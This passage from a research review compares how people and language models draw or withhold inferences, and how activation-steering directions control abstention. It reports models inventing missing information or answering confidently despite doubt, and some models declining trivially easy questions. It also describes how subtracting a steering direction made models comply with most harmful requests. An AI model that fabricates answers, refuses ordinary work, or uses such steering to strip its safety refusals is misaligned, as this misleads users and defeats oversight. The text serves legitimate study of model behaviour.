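A follow-up, *HLB* (Duan, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), repeated the inference test and nine others with 1,905 people and 20 models, including GPT-4o mini. Unlike the original study, it gave people and models the same materials. But it reports only how similar the models' answers were to people's, on a scale where 100 means identical.

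GPT-4o mini scored 57 on the inference test and GPT-4o scored 62. The first version of Mistral 7B had the highest score, 84, but the second and third versions scored only 49 and 47. The scores measure how much models differed from people, but not in which direction. If people accept an inference 80% of the time and a model accepts it 30% of the time, the published formula (with logarithms to base 2) gives a score of 81, and it gives the same score if the percentages are swapped. GPT-4o mini's 57 suggests a wide gap, but the model could have been accepting too many inferences or too few.

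### If Paul mows the lawn

A newer test does show the direction. Someone who says "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you $50" normally means, without saying so, that you won't get the money otherwise. But with "If you're hungry, there's pizza in the oven", the pizza is there whether you are hungry or not. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026) compared how 25 models and 313 people understood such sentences in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. The models were tested in October and November 2025.

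In the most informative items, the "if" part is false. In one, Mary had said "If Paul mows the lawn, he will get 50€", but the lawn has not been mowed. The question is whether it is true, based on what Mary says, that Paul got the money, and the expected answer is no. In the matching pizza item, John is not hungry, and the expected answer is that there is pizza in the oven. People and models answered in their own words, without a list of options.

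People gave the expected answer more than 88% of the time for sentences like the one about the lawn, and 57% of the time for sentences like the one about pizza. The models did much worse on both. But they did about as well as people on control items, where the "if" part was true and the text settled the answer.

In classical logic, "if *p*, then *q*" is false only when *p* is true and *q* is false. If Paul didn't mow the lawn, Mary's statement is true whether or not he got the money, so it doesn't settle whether he did. He could have earned it by cooking dinner. Twelve models answered according to this strict reading, among them GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Eight others answered as if every "if" meant "only if", which gave them the expected answer about the lawn and the wrong one about the pizza. The other five fitted neither pattern.

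The strict readers seem to have abstained. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the expected answer to 11.1% of the lawn items and 2.8% of the pizza items, which fits 4 and 1 out of 36. The expected answer was "no" for every lawn item and "yes" for every pizza item, so a model that always gave the same answer would have got one set entirely right. Gemini could have scored this low by usually saying "yes" about the lawn and "no" about the pizza, but it is far more likely that it usually replied that Mary's words don't settle the matter. Morosi and colleagues describe sorting the models' replies into only "true" and "false", so it is unclear how they recorded such a reply.

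If this reading is right, it is a fairly recent case of models holding back where people nearly always draw a conclusion. It resembles the Milan result, where people fill a gap in the text by assuming what the speaker meant, while the model leaves the gap open, which is correct by the rules of logic.

However, GPT-4o mini, the model tested in both studies, left about half of the COPA pairs undecided in Milan but was one of the eight that read every "if" as "only if". It scored more than 60 percentage points higher on the lawn items than on the pizza items, so it must have drawn the unstated conclusion about the lawn in most cases. Whatever made it answer "none" about event order did not stop it from drawing unstated conclusions here.

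Morosi and colleagues attribute the models' results to a "decontextualization bias", a preference for literal meaning over readings that depend on context. That describes the twelve models that kept to the literal meaning but not the other eight, which went beyond it every time, even where people often didn't. Each group applied a single rule to both kinds of sentence.

The researchers also looked for features that might predict a model's score. Open and closed models did about equally well, and so did models with and without special training in reasoning. The reasoning comparison is shaky, partly because they classed GPT-4o mini as a reasoning model, which it isn't. Language also made little difference, with average scores ranging from 63.9% in English to 65.2% in Catalan.

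### How likely are the crops to die?

Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) found in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* that models committed themselves more strongly than people did. They started from COPA, which also supplied half of the Milan texts. Each COPA item gives a situation and two possible causes or effects. In one, the situation is a drought, and the possible effects are that the crops perished or that the water became contaminated. The researchers took 105 items about effects and separated the two alternatives to get 210 inferences that are more or less likely but never certain.

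A group of 328 people rated how likely each effect was, from 0 to 100, with 25 to 30 ratings per inference. Eight reasoning models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, rated each inference 30 times. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering.

People's ratings clustered near the bottom, middle and top of the scale, with many in between. The models rarely gave middle ratings, and even GPT-5, which gave the most, seldom chose values close to 50. As a result, models and people agreed well on effects that people considered very likely or very unlikely, and poorly on the rest. A new group of 30 people rated 30 of the inferences again, and their averages correlated almost perfectly with the originals (0.98), so careless rating by people doesn't explain the poor agreement.

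The middle of the scale was also where people disagreed most. Kamath and colleagues found no inference that people closely agreed was moderately likely. The ratings for each inference formed a single hump rather than two camps, and the hump was wider for uncertain inferences.

The models' ratings varied much less than people's, and Gemini 3's were less spread out for all 210 inferences. Raising the temperature didn't help, and models often began to produce endless nonsense before their ratings became as varied as people's. Telling models to answer as different people also had little effect.

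Sampling one model 30 times is not much like asking 28 people once each, so some of this difference is expected. Pooling the ratings of all eight models brought them closer to the human ratings, but the ratings from two groups of people were still more similar to each other than the pooled model ratings were to the human ones.

Kamath and colleagues read 100 of the models' written reasoning chains and found that 90 discussed alternative outcomes. In an example about a flat bicycle tire, Kimi K2 judged that the owner would most likely pump it up, but noted that the owner might replace it or take the bike to a shop. Giving models more room to reason did not significantly change their typical rating for any of the 30 inferences the researchers checked. So the strong ratings don't seem to come from overlooking alternatives or from reasoning too briefly.

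This may be compatible with the Milan result, even though the two look like opposites, because a strong rating can be a strong rejection. Suppose people rate two inferences at 40 and 60, while a model rates them at 10 and 90. A filter that keeps everything above 30 would keep both inferences using people's ratings but only one using the model's, so the model would look stricter than people. A filter that keeps everything above 70 would keep neither using people's ratings but one using the model's, so the model would look more lenient.

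De Santis and colleagues told the model not to be excessively strict, so their check had a low cut-off, at least on paper. Extreme judgments would therefore make a model discard inferences that people half believe. They would also explain why, on COPA, Mistral Large 2 rejected many inferences that people accepted and accepted many that people rejected. Nobody has tested this explanation, and Kamath and colleagues did not include either Milan model.

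A rating of 50 means that the effect is as likely as not, which is an answer rather than an abstention. A model that avoids the middle of a scale might still choose "can't tell" if it had that option.

### Questions with something missing

AbstentionBench, which includes the question about the dog's medicine, provides the broadest evidence of models answering too readily. Kirichenko and colleagues reviewed 82 existing datasets and kept 16 in which abstaining is sometimes the right response. These datasets cover subjects from geography to moral dilemmas, and one, BBQ, tests for social bias. The researchers added four sets of mathematics and science questions, bringing the total to more than 35,000 unanswerable questions.

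For three of the four, they made the unanswerable questions by cutting ordinary problems down to their final question. A school mathematics problem might then consist only of a question about how many apples are left. The original versions stayed in the collection, so a model that abstained on everything would do badly on them.

The 20 datasets cover six situations:

- nobody knows the answer
- the question rests on a false premise
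- the answer may have changed since the model's training
- the answer depends on personal opinion
- the background information is incomplete
- it is unclear what the person asking wants

Models abstained on close to 100% of the unanswerable questions in a set of famous unknowns, but on close to none of those in MediQ, a set of medical questions. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 32B had the best averages, but no model led on every dataset. Size hardly mattered, since versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally often. When models did abstain, they were usually right to, so over-abstention was not much of a problem.

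Kirichenko and colleagues found that training in reasoning made models worse at abstaining. They compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, and the reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average. The two were s1.1, based on Qwen 2.5 32B, and a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects that such training concentrates on. The models often made up the missing information, or expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer. Letting them reason for longer made their answers to ordinary questions more accurate but generally reduced abstention further.

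The 24% is an average over only two pairs of models, but a separate comparison supports it. The Tülu models are public snapshots of one model at successive stages of training. Over the whole of training, they improved at abstaining, except when background information was missing. The last stage, which rewards answers that a program can check, made them abstain less, as one would expect if such rewards encourage guessing.

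A language model labeled which replies were abstentions, and its labels matched human ones 88% of the time in a sample of replies from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. A 12% error rate matters when models have close scores. The sample included no replies from reasoning models, and if the judge mislabeled those more often, the comparison between reasoning and ordinary models could also be distorted.

The 20 models are also less varied than one might expect. The main comparison used ten, and the others were reasoning versions, base models and Tülu snapshots. All date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for current models.

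### Choosing what to ask

One objection to AbstentionBench is that a model might recognise that information is missing but assume something reasonable in order to be helpful. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) avoids much of this objection. Each of its problems lacks exactly one piece of information, and the model has to choose, from a list, the question that would supply it.

Li and colleagues' simplest example is about Janet, who had some eggs and ate one. How many does she have now? If *x*₀ is the number she started with and *x*₁ the number she ate, the answer is *y* = *x*₀ − *x*₁. The problem gives *x*₁ = 1 but not *x*₀, so nobody can work out *y*. A model should ask how many eggs Janet had at the start, not how many she ate or whether the problem is already complete. Li and colleagues distinguish such gaps from ambiguity, where a question has several meanings, each with an answer.

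There are three kinds of problem. The mathematics problems resemble the one about Janet's eggs. The logic problems contain rules about an imaginary Alice, such as that she is stubborn if she is jittery and strange, and a question about whether she has some other quality. The planning problems involve a partly hidden stack of toy blocks, and finding the shortest way to rearrange them requires one more observation.

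The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best models chose the right question more than 80% of the time in mathematics, but only 40% to 50% of the time in logic and planning. The tasks are not equally hard, since a typical mathematics problem has three or four options while a planning problem has about 46. But models often failed to find the missing fact even in problems they could solve once given it.

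Li and colleagues also let models answer "not sure" on the toy-block planning problems, but the models tended not to. Being offered such an option is one obvious reason why the two models in the Milan study might have abstained so often, but it was not enough to make models of about the same age do so on the block problems.

### What separates the tasks

The tasks differ in many ways at once, which makes it hard to say why models hold back in some and not in others.

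| Task | Result | Was abstaining on offer? | Evidence | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event order (De Santis and colleagues) | Models abstained more than people | Yes | A given text | People's majority answer |
| "If" sentences (Morosi and colleagues) | About half of the models held back | No list, free replies | A given text | People's usual reading |
| Garbled sentences (Cai and colleagues) | ChatGPT inferred more than people | No | A given text | People's answers |
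| Trivia with an error (Cai and colleagues) | Models objected too rarely | Yes, by answering "wrong" | Mostly memory | The correct answer |
| Likelihood ratings (Kamath and colleagues) | Models avoided the middle | No | A text and general knowledge | People's ratings |
| AbstentionBench (Kirichenko and colleagues) | Models answered too readily | Mostly free replies | Both | The correct response |
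| Planning with blocks (Li and colleagues) | Models rarely said "not sure" | Yes | A given text | The correct answer |

Researchers have tested how the option to abstain affects models' answers by asking the same models the same questions with and without it. Bao and Srikumar used questions about how long events feel, and Kumaran and colleagues used factual questions. When given the option, some models abstained often and others hardly at all, although the prompt for the factual questions also urged caution.

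The wording of the option may also matter. "No clear relation" describes the text and can be the correct answer, while "not sure" expresses the model's own uncertainty and "wrong" rejects the question. Models chose the first often and the other two rarely, but no study has compared all three on the same questions.

Some questions take an answer for granted. Asking how much medicine to give a dog implies that there is an amount to give, and asking which comic strip features Snoopy the cat implies that there is such a strip. The question about Sharon's foot doesn't imply an answer in this way, since it can be answered "no". Models answered too readily in the first two cases and held back in the third, which fits the idea that they tend to accept what a question assumes.

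This contrast is only observational, since the studies used different questions, different subjects and mostly different models. To test the idea, researchers could ask models about the same missing information in two ways, for example "What dose should I give her?" and "Is there enough information here to work out the dose?" If the idea is right, models should do much better on the second question. For event order, the pair could be "Did John read the book before or after he came back to Boston?" and "Does the text settle when John read the book?"

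AbstentionBench gives little support for the idea that models are more careful when they have a text in front of them and can check what it contains. Models did best on famous unknowns, where they had only their memory to go on, and had persistent trouble with incomplete background information. But famous unknowns may be easy because the training data probably contains many statements that nobody knows the answer. The mathematics problems with deleted text test what happens when information disappears, because the question stays the same, but they don't test whether the source of the information matters. That would take a set of facts that a model knows, some of which the researchers also supply in a passage.

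In both matched pairs of models tested, training in reasoning lowered abstention. Neither Milan model had such training. If the effect carried over to event order, a current reasoning model would leave fewer pairs of events undecided than the Milan models did. But several reasoning models were among the strict readers of "if" sentences, so the effect may not carry over to every kind of unstated inference.

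These studies judged models by different standards. Models seemed to hold back in Milan and in the study of "if" sentences, which compared them with people. AbstentionBench and QuestBench compared them with correct answers, and there they seemed to answer too readily. The same set of answers could show both patterns. Suppose a text leaves the order of 100 pairs of events open, and people abstain on 5 pairs while a model abstains on 35. The model is much more cautious than people, but it has still made up an order for 65 pairs.

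People sometimes conclude too much, and Ning and colleagues suspected their annotators of doing so. The choice of standard can also change a result greatly. On the "if" sentences, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed nearly every critical item by the human standard but probably passed most of them by the rules of logic.

The standard can't explain everything, because models also went further than people in three of the comparisons. Models gave stronger likelihood ratings, and ChatGPT read more into garbled sentences and caught fewer errors in trivia questions. We don't know whether models also go further than people on AbstentionBench, because Kirichenko and colleagues compared models with an answer key, not with people. If people answered the same questions, many might also calculate a dose for a dog without knowing its weight.

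## Whether abstention is a general trait of a model

Models as a group are not cautious on every task, but one model could still be more cautious than the others on all of them. Similarly, a shy person tends to be among the quieter people at both a party and a lecture, even though nearly everyone talks more at the party. So the mixed results across tasks don't rule out a general trait. If there is one, the same models should be the more hesitant ones on each task.

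Even without a general trait, differences in ability or the wording of a prompt could produce a stable ranking of models by how often they abstain. It is reasonable for a weak model to abstain more on every task, so the ranking has to hold among models of similar ability. It also has to hold when the prompt is reworded, because otherwise it only shows how models respond to one prompt.

### Do the same models hold back each time?

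*Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing directly whether abstention is a general trait. It ranked models by how often they declined factual questions in each of eight settings. Agreement between the rankings, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.86, where 1 means that all the rankings are identical. This corresponds to an average correlation of 0.84 between any two rankings.

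Much of that agreement was associated with ability. After the researchers controlled for each model's share of right answers, W fell to 0.44. That corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.36 if W was calculated from eight settings, or about 0.25 if it was calculated from four. The number of settings is unclear because the researchers give 0.25 as the W of random rankings, which is the value for four settings. Eight random rankings would average 0.125.

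This correction probably removes too much. A model that declines more questions gets fewer right for that reason alone, so adjusting for right answers also removes some of the caution. On the other hand, the eight settings are fairly similar tasks. Four use the same questions with different instructions, and the other four also ask for facts.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1 beat GPT-4o on two sets of questions with false premises in AbstentionBench, which covers more varied questions, but not in general. Models that solved more school mathematics problems were better at abstaining when a problem had text missing. But the more accurate models abstained less on questions whose answers had changed since training, so no single correction for ability would suit both kinds of question.

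*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) tested 20 models on 524 questions in six very different tasks, from learning made-up words to comparing numbers. In five of the tasks, each model answered and then chose whether to keep or withdraw its answer. In the sixth, it decided beforehand whether to answer, ask for a hint or decline. Eight models behaved the same way throughout, and the other twelve varied by task. These counts are rough because each model received each question only once, and moving the cut-offs between categories by five percentage points would reclassify about half of the models.

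The evidence that abstention is a general trait of a model is mixed. Five of the eight consistent models almost never withdrew anything, and four of those five were Google's Gemini models, which suggests a trait. But one of the four, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was also among the models that interpreted "if" sentences strictly in the study by Morosi and colleagues, where it apparently declined to draw a conclusion nearly every time.

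DeepSeek-R1's results are even odder. It withdrew 91% to 99% of its answers in the first five tasks, although it got every question right in the four that Cacioli scored for accuracy. In the sixth, it declined 98.6% of questions, including one about the chemical formula for water. But when Kamath and colleagues asked how likely an event was, it was one of the models that committed themselves more strongly than people did. Either study alone would give the wrong idea of how cautious DeepSeek-R1 is.

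### Similar ability, different rates

Models of similar ability can abstain at very different rates, as one would expect if caution were partly separate from ability. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares small versions of Qwen, Gemma and Llama that all answered 30% to 32% of questions correctly. On questions about events after its training, Llama declined 97.5% of the ones it failed to answer correctly, but Qwen and Gemma did not show this pattern.

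Much larger and newer models differ just as widely. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked eight of them 194 multiple-choice questions drawn from Arctic research. Each question came in two versions, one with the right answer among the four options and one with a wrong answer in its place. Both versions also offered "I abstain from answering." The last column below is calculated from the published scores.

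| Model | Abstained, right answer listed | Abstained, right answer missing | Right when it answered, right answer listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% | 68% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 8.6% | 60% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | 58% |
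| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% | 52% |

Each model had its own abstention rate, which stayed roughly the same whether or not a right answer was available. Removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average.

ChatGPT Astra's abstention rate is hard to attribute to weak ability, since it was right on 92% of the questions it answered. Sol, a related model, correctly answered 57% of all the questions that had a right answer, while Astra correctly answered only 34%. If Astra could have matched Sol by answering everything, abstaining kept it from giving right answers to at least 23% of those questions. The cause is less clear for Claude Sonnet 5, which skipped about half of the questions but was no more accurate on the rest than Gemini 3.8 Flash, which skipped few. Sonnet may have less knowledge of the Arctic, or it may be poor at selecting which questions to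 skip.

The Claude models abstain at similar rates, and so do the Gemini models, but OpenAI's models are at both extremes. A model's developer is therefore not always enough to predict how often it will abstain. No Arctic scientist checked the questions, and a model could reasonably abstain on a bad one, but all eight models were given the same questions.

### Changing the wording

Instructions greatly change how often models abstain, but not necessarily how the models rank. Pan and colleagues gave five models four sets of instructions, ranging from bold to cautious. On average, the gap between a model's highest and lowest refusal rates was about as large as its average rate. This was also true of a version of Mistral Large, the family that includes one of the Milan models. Relative to its average, a model's skill at choosing which questions to refuse varied less than a quarter as much as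 its refusal rate did.

Renaming the option to abstain matters less. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) added "Unknown" to true-or-false logic questions that all had a definite answer. Three models chose it 34.5% of the time. Replacing "Unknown" with "Indeterminate" or "I don't know" made no significant difference, and moving the option to another position changed the rate by at most 4 percentage points. The models chose the option at similar rates even when it was a random word such as "Cerulean". One model wrote that it was using the word "as a placeholder for uncertainty".

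The kind of question mattered far more. When Ling and colleagues added "Unknown" to ordinary multiple-choice questions, the same models chose it about 2% of the time. Difficulty can't explain this, because GPT-5.4-nano abstained more often on an easier set of questions. It abstained on 22% of a set of logic questions and 6% of a set of multiple-choice reasoning questions, although without the extra option it got 84% of the logic questions right and only 51% of the reasoning questions.

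GPT-5.4-nano abstained most on five of the six datasets, as expected if abstention is a general trait of a model. It was also the least accurate on all six, so its frequent abstention could just as well reflect low ability.

Ling and colleagues repeated the logic questions on which models had abstained, this time without "Unknown" as an option. The models got about 66% right, and the researchers conclude that abstaining was a bias rather than an inability. But a model would also get 66% if it worked out about a third of the answers and guessed the rest, so most of the abstentions may have been reasonable.

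### How to find an abstention direction

Researchers have also looked for a general trait inside models. A model processes text in layers, and each layer represents the text as a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can treat this list as a point in space and test whether abstaining corresponds to moving the point in a particular direction.

The method comes from safety research. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) subtracted a model's average activations on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. Removing the resulting direction from the activations largely stopped chat models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

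To find an abstention direction, researchers average a model's activations over questions that call for abstention (μ₊) and over questions that don't (μ₋), then subtract: **r** = μ₊ − μ₋. If there were only two numbers per question, averages of (3, 1) and (1, 1) would give a direction of (2, 0), so only the first number would matter. To steer the model, they add a multiple of the direction to its activations as it writes: **x**′ = **x** + *m***r̂**, where **r̂** is **r** scaled to length 1. A positive *m* should make the model abstain more, and a negative *m* less.

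### Ambiguity, ignorance and harm

In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) calculated separate directions for three reasons to abstain: an ambiguous question, a gap in the model's knowledge, and a harmful request. They mainly studied Qwen3-4B, a small model with 36 layers and 2,560 numbers per layer, and repeated the steering experiments on Llama-3.2-3B.

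If the two sets of questions differ in topic, the direction will partly capture the topic. Itai and colleagues avoided this by changing as little as possible within each pair. For example, removing "2006" from "When did the 2006 film *Casino Royale* come out?" makes the question ambiguous, because more than one film has that name. For gaps in knowledge, they replaced a real novel with an invented one, and for harm, they turned a request about picking a lock into one about planning meals. They used 64 pairs to calculate each direction and another 128 to test it.

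Without steering, Qwen3-4B refused all the harmful requests and rarely declined answerable questions of any kind. Adding a direction in some of the middle layers raised correct abstention on ambiguous and unknowable questions, but also raised over-abstention for all three kinds. Subtracting a direction lowered correct abstention for all three. Random directions had no clear effect, and very strong steering made the model repeat itself or break down.

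One question asked when "the bill" was introduced to the Pledge of Allegiance, without saying which bill. Qwen3-4B at first confidently answered 1940, but it asked which bill the user meant when the ambiguity direction was added.

The three directions overlapped only a little. Their cosine similarities were 0.19 for knowledge and harm, 0.16 for ambiguity and knowledge, and 0.09 for ambiguity and harm, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. Random directions in a space this large typically have similarities within about 0.02 of zero, so the overlap is larger than chance would produce.

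Even a small overlap between two directions can change a model's answers. The harm and knowledge directions have a similarity of 0.19, so a push of 16 units along the harm direction, the size Itai and colleagues usually used, also moves the activations about 3 units along the knowledge direction, and small pushes already had a noticeable effect. When they subtracted the harm direction, the model named an actress for a film character it had previously said it didn't recall. Steering along the knowledge or harm direction changed answers to the other two kinds of question, but steering along the ambiguity direction affected questions about unknown things and not harmful requests.

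Low similarity between the directions found for two kinds of abstention is weak evidence that the two are separate, because the similarity depends on how the directions are found. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* reports six ways of finding a refusal direction in one model. The six fell into two families, and directions from different families had similarities of 0.09 to 0.27, although all six were meant to capture the same behaviour.

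### One direction for many questions

Lim and colleagues looked for what different kinds of abstention have in common. They calculated one direction from each of three collections: questions about a passage that lacks the answer, unsolvable mathematics problems, and questions with false premises. They used singular value decomposition to find the single direction that best lines up with all three. This direction captured 55% to 67% of their combined squared length, compared with 33% for three unrelated directions. It was almost identical to the plain average of the three.

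Adding this shared direction made three models from different companies abstain on 78% to 100% of answerable questions they had previously answered. They also abstained on 88% to 93% of trivia questions, which weren't used to calculate the direction. Adding a random direction of the same strength never raised abstention above 13%. On questions where models had rightly abstained, subtracting the shared direction cut abstention from 100% to between 2% and 41%.

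Lim and colleagues then tested the direction on four more sets of 50 prompts. Each cell shows the abstention rate before and after they added the direction.

| Prompts | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective questions | 20% → 94% | 24% → 92% | 24% → 98% |
| Ambiguous questions | 14% → 92% | 4% → 92% | 0% → 88% |
| Recent or fast-changing facts | 44% → 96% | 16% → 94% | 2% → 96% |
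| Small talk | 14% → 90% | 8% → 64% | 8% → 86% |

Abstaining makes sense for the first three sets but not for small talk. Llama normally answered "Hey man, what's up?" by saying it was just there to help. With the direction added, it said there was no earlier conversation or context. Qwen's 64% abstention rate understates the effect because it counts 13 unusable replies among the 50. Qwen abstained in 32 of the 37 usable ones.

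The direction may therefore represent withholding in general rather than a judgment that a question can't be answered. Getting these results also required a large added vector in Llama and Qwen, 65% as long as a typical activation at that layer. In Gemma, it was only 5% as long.

Before steering, Llama abstained more than the other two models on three of the four sets, including small talk, and slightly less on subjective questions. This is roughly what we would expect if abstention were a general trait of a model. But Llama is also the oldest of the three, which is a good reason to abstain on recent facts, and three models are too few to establish a pattern.

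### Abstention and refusal inside models

The shared abstention direction and the safety-refusal direction produce different replies. Lim and colleagues asked Llama who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony. Llama replied that there was no record of such a person when they added the abstention direction, and that it couldn't provide information on that when they added the refusal direction. Across the three models, 87% to 96% of valid replies under the abstention direction cited reasons such as missing information or false premises, while 96% to 100% under the refusal direction were worded like safety refusals.

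Even so, weakening abstention also weakened refusal. Without steering, the models complied with at most 5% of 100 harmful requests. After Lim and colleagues subtracted the abstention direction, which they had calculated entirely from harmless questions, Llama answered 88% of the requests, Qwen 72% and Gemma 100%. A separate classifier judged 84% of Llama's replies harmful, 36% of Qwen's and 94% of Gemma's.

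The abstention and refusal directions had similarities of 0.25 to 0.68, so the researchers removed the part of the abstention direction that lay along the refusal direction and repeated the test. The share of harmful requests answered fell to 40% in Qwen and 42% in Gemma, but barely changed in Llama, at 87%. The overlap therefore explains some of the link between abstention and refusal in Qwen and Gemma, but almost none of it in Llama.

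Other researchers disagree about how much knowledge-based and safety refusals share. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, found that the two have a dominant direction in common and differ sharply only in the final layers. What they learned from safety refusals carried over to knowledge-based ones better than the reverse. Lim and colleagues cite an analysis by Aaliyan (2026) that found no common dominant direction. Both findings could be correct for what each study measured, because the studies used different models and questions, and the method matters a great deal.

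### Brakes and slow drivers

The steering experiments show that several kinds of abstention partly share a mechanism, and that researchers can trigger it. They don't show how readily a model abstains without steering, which can differ widely between models. In the table above, Llama abstained on 44% of questions about fast-changing facts before steering and Gemma on 2%, but strong steering brought both to 96%.

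Neither steering study tested the order of events. The "fast-changing facts" are things like who holds a post now, and recalling them is a different problem from deciding whether John read the book before he came to Boston. A useful next step would be to calculate an open model's abstention direction from ordinary questions, then check whether its activations tend in that direction, without steering, on the event pairs it leaves undecided. That would show whether the model uses the same mechanism to choose "no clear relation" as to say "I don't know".

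Testing whether abstention is a general trait would require many models. Each model would answer several kinds of questions, including questions about event order, in several wordings, both with and without an option to abstain. The answers given without that option would measure ability. About 30 models would give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 in abstention between two tasks.

The Milan experiment allows a crude version of this comparison because both of its models did two tasks. GPT-4o mini left more event pairs undecided on the COPA texts than Mistral Large 2 did, but Mistral seemed stricter, relative to people, about discarding inferences. If caution were a general trait, the same model should have been more cautious on both tasks. The difference in undecided pairs could be chance, though, so this reversal is weak evidence against a trait.

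GPT-4o mini's readiness to answer in the "if" sentences and in Hintsanen's tests points the same way.
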